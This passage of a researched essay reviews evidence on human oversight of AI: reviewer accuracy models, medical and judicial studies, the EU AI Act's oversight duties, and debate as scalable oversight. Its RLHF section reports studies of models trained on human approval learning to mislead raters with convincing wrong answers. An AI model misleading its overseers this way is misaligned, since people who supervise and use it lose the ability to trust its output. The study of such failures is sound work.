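In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to follow it. This fits the pooled results, in which the combination outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). As AI systems overtake people on more tasks, more reviewers will be in the second situation.

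The better of people alone and AI alone is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better. Most of the systems were also simpler than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches their earlier finding, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

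Medical trials with language models suggest the same. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), giving doctors access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

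A person working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. Doctors reached the right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. They would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting all of CORA's answers.

People and AI can do better when neither reviews the other's work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Combined human and AI judgements were more accurate than those of either group alone because people and models made different errors. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

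### A reviewer who helps at 90% and harms at 99%

The formula for a lay user's final accuracy also applies to a reviewer. In the earlier example, a user with *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.60 raised a chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 91.8%.

Now give the same reviewer a system that is right 99% of the time:

final accuracy = 0.99 × [0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60] + 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.9738

Review now removes about 0.4 percentage points of error and adds about 2.0, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.4%. With these values, review stops helping once the system is right more than about 94.7% of the time.

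Out of 10,000 outputs, this reviewer rejects 555, but only 60 of those outputs are wrong. Colleagues may start to ignore the reviewer's objections if about nine in ten are mistaken. A real reviewer might also do worse than the calculation suggests, since people who see only one error in every hundred outputs may stop looking carefully, which would raise *b*.

The next table shows some ways to make review useful again. All the numbers are invented.

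| Review of 10,000 outputs, 9,900 of them right | Errors fixed | Errors added | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Everything, by the same reviewer | 36 | 198 | 9,738 |
| Everything, but wrongly rejecting only 0.5% of right outputs | 36 | 20 | 9,916 |
| Everything, but finding the right answer after 95% of rejections | 57 | 25 | 9,932 |
| Only 500 flagged outputs, which include 60 of the 100 errors | 22 | 9 | 9,913 |

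Professional training and records matter most in the fourth row. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis does little harm if further tests lead back to it, although the tests take time and money. The last row depends on software that can pick out doubtful cases. Only 88% of the flagged outputs are right, so the original reviewer is useful again without becoming more skilled.

The table also counts every error equally. In the second row, the reviewer adds 5.5 errors for each one fixed, which is still worthwhile if the fixed errors are more than 5.5 times as harmful as the added ones. That could be true of a reviewer who catches missed cancers but also orders some unnecessary follow-up appointments. A caseworker who stops a few wrongful payments but wrongly cuts off many families makes things worse.

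### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

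These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

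Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had just been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system not harm the careers of people whose employers measure them by the number of cases they process.

Ben Green argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that many policies rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide effectively. Requiring oversight can then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person will check it, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm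 at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence for public review.

One reply is that some people do oversee algorithms well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. But a rule that lets every judge override the algorithm also lets the less accurate ones do so. So the study weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports Green's demand for evidence about the people who will do the job.

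The evidence against overseers also has limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment were not detectably different from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the assessment, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the assessment had been wrong.

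Oversight can have purposes other than accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may be entitled to explain their situation to somebody who can change the decision, and somebody must be able to switch off a failing system. A caseworker can serve both purposes without making decisions more accurate on average. Green's objection still applies when an agency presents the caseworker as proof that its decisions are accurate. The agency could test that claim by mixing cases with known answers into the caseworker's normal work.

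### When the overseer's approval trains the model

Raters have a different kind of influence, because their judgements shape the model's future answers. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or grade a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If raters approve of a convincing wrong answer, the training rewards that answer as it would a correct one.

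The earlier symbols show how strong this effect can be. If a model is right with probability *p*, and raters approve of right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, then

approval = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.60), and raters approve 90% of its right answers (*a* = 0.90) and 72% of its wrong ones (*b* = 0.72). These values are based on how weakly Steyvers and colleagues' readers told right answers from wrong ones. Overall approval is then 82.8%. Raising the model's accuracy by ten percentage points raises approval by only 1.8 points, to 84.6%. Making its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones raises approval to 90%, with no gain in accuracy. The reward for being right depends on how well raters discriminate between right and wrong answers (*a* − *b*), so raters who can't spot errors reward a model little for avoiding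 them.

This picture is simplified, since developers can hire specialists as raters and check some mathematics and code automatically. But raters may well share the preferences of ordinary users. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, users favoured longer answers and liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

The best-known experiment on this question is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more of the models' output after training, although it was hardly more accurate. In one version of the question task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training.

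In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the study's code that may explain much of this result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The programming experiment also rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests rather than for human approval, though the study's researchers had chosen those tests to imitate how people check code. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but the original study doesn't establish how often it does.

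### Can debate help people judge what they don't know?

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One solution, proposed in 2018, is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false argument will be harder to defend than to expose.

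An influential early test supported this idea. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. But the debaters could quote from the story, so they gave judges facts as well as arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work in which debates without such hidden information didn't consistently help judges that were themselves AI models.

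Two recent experiments tested debate on people who often started with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 that GPT-4o debated. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, chosen regardless of whether it was right.

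| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Judges improved after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser, who could be very persuasive when wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time after a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

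The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. Judges chose between two options, so 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing, and the debate group had started well below that level. The two groups finished about nine points apart, but each had fewer than 100 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Groups of judges who voted after a debate did somewhat better, at 62.5%.

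The comparison also favours debate because the single adviser was wrong about half the time. In everyday use, people who simply followed a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time, and neither experiment shows that debate would improve on that. The experiments apply to an overseer who has no good reason to assume that the model is right, such as a developer checking whether a new model is honest.

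Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler aids in a situation closer to ordinary use. They told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and asked them difficult questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Some people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

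Judging may also get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which several methods of oversight, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its supervisor. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either the chatbot or people alone. The people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, and that advantage shrinks with each new model.
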